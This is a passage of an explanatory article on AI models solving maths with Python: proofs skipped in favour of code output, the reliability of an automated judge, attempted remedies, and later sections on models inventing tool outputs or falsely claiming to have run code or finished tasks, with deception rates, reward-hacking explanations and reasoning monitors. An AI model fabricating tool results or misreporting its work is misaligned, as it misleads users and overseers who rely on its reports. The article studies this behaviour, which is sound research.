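The program was essential because the algebra alone had missed two of the three sets. It also showed that no other set exists up to the bound. But the question is about all positive integers, and a search up to a bound can't rule out a solution above it.

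A short argument closes the gap. Let n be the smallest of the six numbers. The third pair's product is at most

(n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20

The other two products are smallest when they use the four smallest numbers and pair the lowest with the highest, so their sum is at least

n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = 2n² + 6n + 2

The two sides can therefore be equal only if 2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20, which simplifies to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, so n is at most 6. Once the model has shown this, a program that checks the starting numbers 1 to 6 completes a proof. Without this bound, the same code and output only suggest the answer.

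In another of the paper's examples, a chess king starts in the corner of a 7 × 7 grid and may not move within its column. The question is how many cells it can visit without returning to one. o4-mini gave the correct answer, 43. A program can prove that 43 is possible by listing 43 different cells with a legal move from each to the next. To prove that 44 is impossible, it would have to rule out every longer path. An exhaustive search would be a valid proof because the grid is finite, but o4-mini's solution only asserted that a sharper way of counting gives 43 as the maximum.

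The missing argument is that every move changes the column by one, so the king alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns have 21 cells. Since the king starts in an odd column, it can visit at most 22 cells in odd columns, or 21 + 22 = 43 cells in total.

Claude Opus 4 relied on even fewer cases when a problem asked for a formula that holds for every n from 2 upwards. After some failed attempts at a program, the model found that its constructions for n = 2, 3 and 4 reached 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n, which equals 0, 1 and 4. The simpler formula (n − 2)² gives the same three numbers, but at n = 5 it gives 9 instead of 11. The three cases were therefore not enough to determine which formula was right, even though the code had worked correctly.

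In all three examples, the model needed to check whether the output supported a claim as broad as the one it was making, though it had no reason to doubt the output itself. A test that scores only the final answer gives full marks whether or not the model does this check.

### How far to trust the judging

GPT-5 was the only judge of preferences and missing steps, and the paper reports no comparison of its individual verdicts with human ones. Each comparison sets a model against itself, so a bias toward one company's writing style should affect both sides equally. A bias against solutions that cite code would not cancel out, and the judge's instructions may encourage it by listing "unoriginal strategies" as a type of error. A valid search through all the cases could lose points for that reason.

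Counting missing steps has a different weakness, because a solution can skip much of the reference solution by taking another valid route. Even without Python, the models' correct answers left out 46% of the reference steps on average. Only the difference between the versions with and without Python is informative, and it is 2.6 points. The step scores are also questionable, since they put GPT-4.1-mini far above GPT-5. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that the kind of model used to produce these scores handles long chains of reasoning poorly.

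Chance may also account for some of the differences. GPT-4.1 with Python answered 270 of the 1,000 problems correctly, so its preference rate is based on at most about 270 comparisons. With a sample that size, 54.4% is within the range expected from a judge with no preference. GPT-5 solved many more problems, so its 56.0% is less likely to be due to chance.

The researchers also read 70 solutions themselves. For each model, they picked the ten correct answers with the most missing steps, from those where the judge had preferred the version without Python and the step scores had flagged an error. They found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. This confirms that the pattern exists, but nearly half of the solutions that looked worst by every automatic measure did not show it. Because the sample was selected this way, the 54.3% does not measure how common the problem is among ordinary solutions.

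A missing argument doesn't matter to a user who needs only the number 43, as long as it is right. But a user who wants a proof, or who has no answer key and must decide whether to rely on the number, needs to know that the model found it by searching and did not prove it.

### Two attempted remedies

The team tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was an instruction after each problem to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution by mathematical reasoning. The second was preference training. GPT-4.1 wrote the preferred solutions with the added instruction, then produced the rejected ones by rewriting passages of the same solutions to rely on the code's output and skip steps. Both versions kept the same numbers and correct answer, so the training could not simply reward correct answers.

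| GPT-4.1 | Correct (%) | Reference steps missing (%) | Preferred over the ordinary version with Python (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Python | 24.6 | 48.1 | 54.4 |
| With Python | 27.0 | 49.9 | – |
| With Python and the instruction | 25.1 | 49.4 | 52.7 |
| With Python, after preference training | 27.6 | 46.6 | 58.2 |

The instruction removed almost all of the accuracy that Python had added. It resembles the prompt in Xu and colleagues' study that described the code's output as only auxiliary. Telling a model to give less weight to a working interpreter can also lead it to discard correct results.

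Preference training did better on both counts, although it raised accuracy over ordinary tool use by only six questions in 1,000. The judge's preference for the trained model is harder to interpret, because the team had told GPT-4.1 to use phrases such as "the computation suggests" in the rejected solutions. The training may partly have taught the model to avoid that wording, and a judge looking for gaps in the reasoning may also react to it. The step scores fell slightly after both remedies.

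### Why a real output prevents invention only when there is a tool

In all these solutions, the interpreter ran the code. A model can also present an output that no program produced. It cannot do this in an ordinary tool call, because the software stops generation and inserts the real result.

This protection comes from the software, and the model's text can look the same without it. If a developer has not connected an interpreter, nothing stops the model at the marker. It goes on to write the most probable next text, which here is something that looks like the program's output. For 299 × 89, that could be 26,911, the wrong product that one model gave when asked directly.

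A model can also make up a result when a connected tool fails and the software skips it, as with Cobbe and colleagues' calculator. Leaving tool outputs out of the training loss, as ToRA did, does not prevent this, because a language model can continue any text with a plausible number.

Halting generation at a marker also does not prevent false claims in ordinary sentences. A model can write that it ran a program and got 26,911 without having written a program or a marker, even when a working interpreter is available. It can also misreport an output that it did receive. Such a claim does more harm than a wrong number alone, because readers have good reason to trust a result more if Python seems to have computed it.

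Checking whether a program ran is easy, unlike judging the quality of an argument, because the software keeps a record of its calls. Users of a chat service, however, often see only the model's account of what it ran.

### From o3 to GPT-5

In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code that it had no means of running. The *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report OpenAI published with GPT-5 that August, states that o3 "would sometimes make false claims about actions it had taken" and sometimes reported finishing tasks that it had not finished.

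OpenAI suggests that reinforcement learning can teach such behaviour, since a model may learn to trick a fallible grader if doing so earns a high reward. Training on mathematics can allow this when the reward depends only on the final answer, as in ReTool, because a false account of how the model found the answer does not lower the reward.

To counter this, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for saying so. In some tasks, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return error codes. Others were coding jobs without the necessary network access or hardware, or questions missing something they depended on, such as an image. OpenAI then measured how often each model's responses misrepresented what it had done or knew.

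| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The improvement is large, but these tests closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, GPT-5 declined 53% of the time and o3 44%. Because AbstentionBench measures something different, the smaller gain is only a hint that the training carries over less well to unfamiliar situations. The broken tools in the earlier tests were either missing or returned error codes, so those tests do not show what GPT-5 does with a plausible but false search result.

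OpenAI also ran a monitor over the models' private reasoning in a large set of conversations that resembled real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. In a separate validation, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it found 84% of the deceptive conversations. The flags cover many kinds of deception, such as omitting sources the model was told to cite, so the share involving invented tool use is unknown.

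### Claude models without the tools they needed

Anthropic tested its models on 500 requests that called for a tool the model did not have, such as one for running code, reading a file or querying a database. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases, compared with 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

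The older models often wrote a tool call and then made up its results, as if they had come from a shell or a database. This failure is to be expected when nothing stops generation after the call. Mythos Preview usually said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. It still invented something in about 15% of cases, even though these requests made it easy to notice that a tool was missing.

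The rates are much lower when a model has working tools and is judged on whether its final report matches what it did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes an automatic classifier that flagged reinforcement learning episodes in which the model's final report contradicted its actions. On tasks that the earlier models had also trained on, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.18% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.16% and 0.30% for other recent models.

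These percentages probably understate the problem, because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases. They also cover training tasks, not conversations with users, and they include false statements of every kind, so they do not show how often a model reports a test it never ran. In a separate audit, an investigator model placed Claude models in thousands of simulated situations, and Mythos 5.1 was again less likely than earlier models to invent missing inputs or to claim falsely that it had completed a task.
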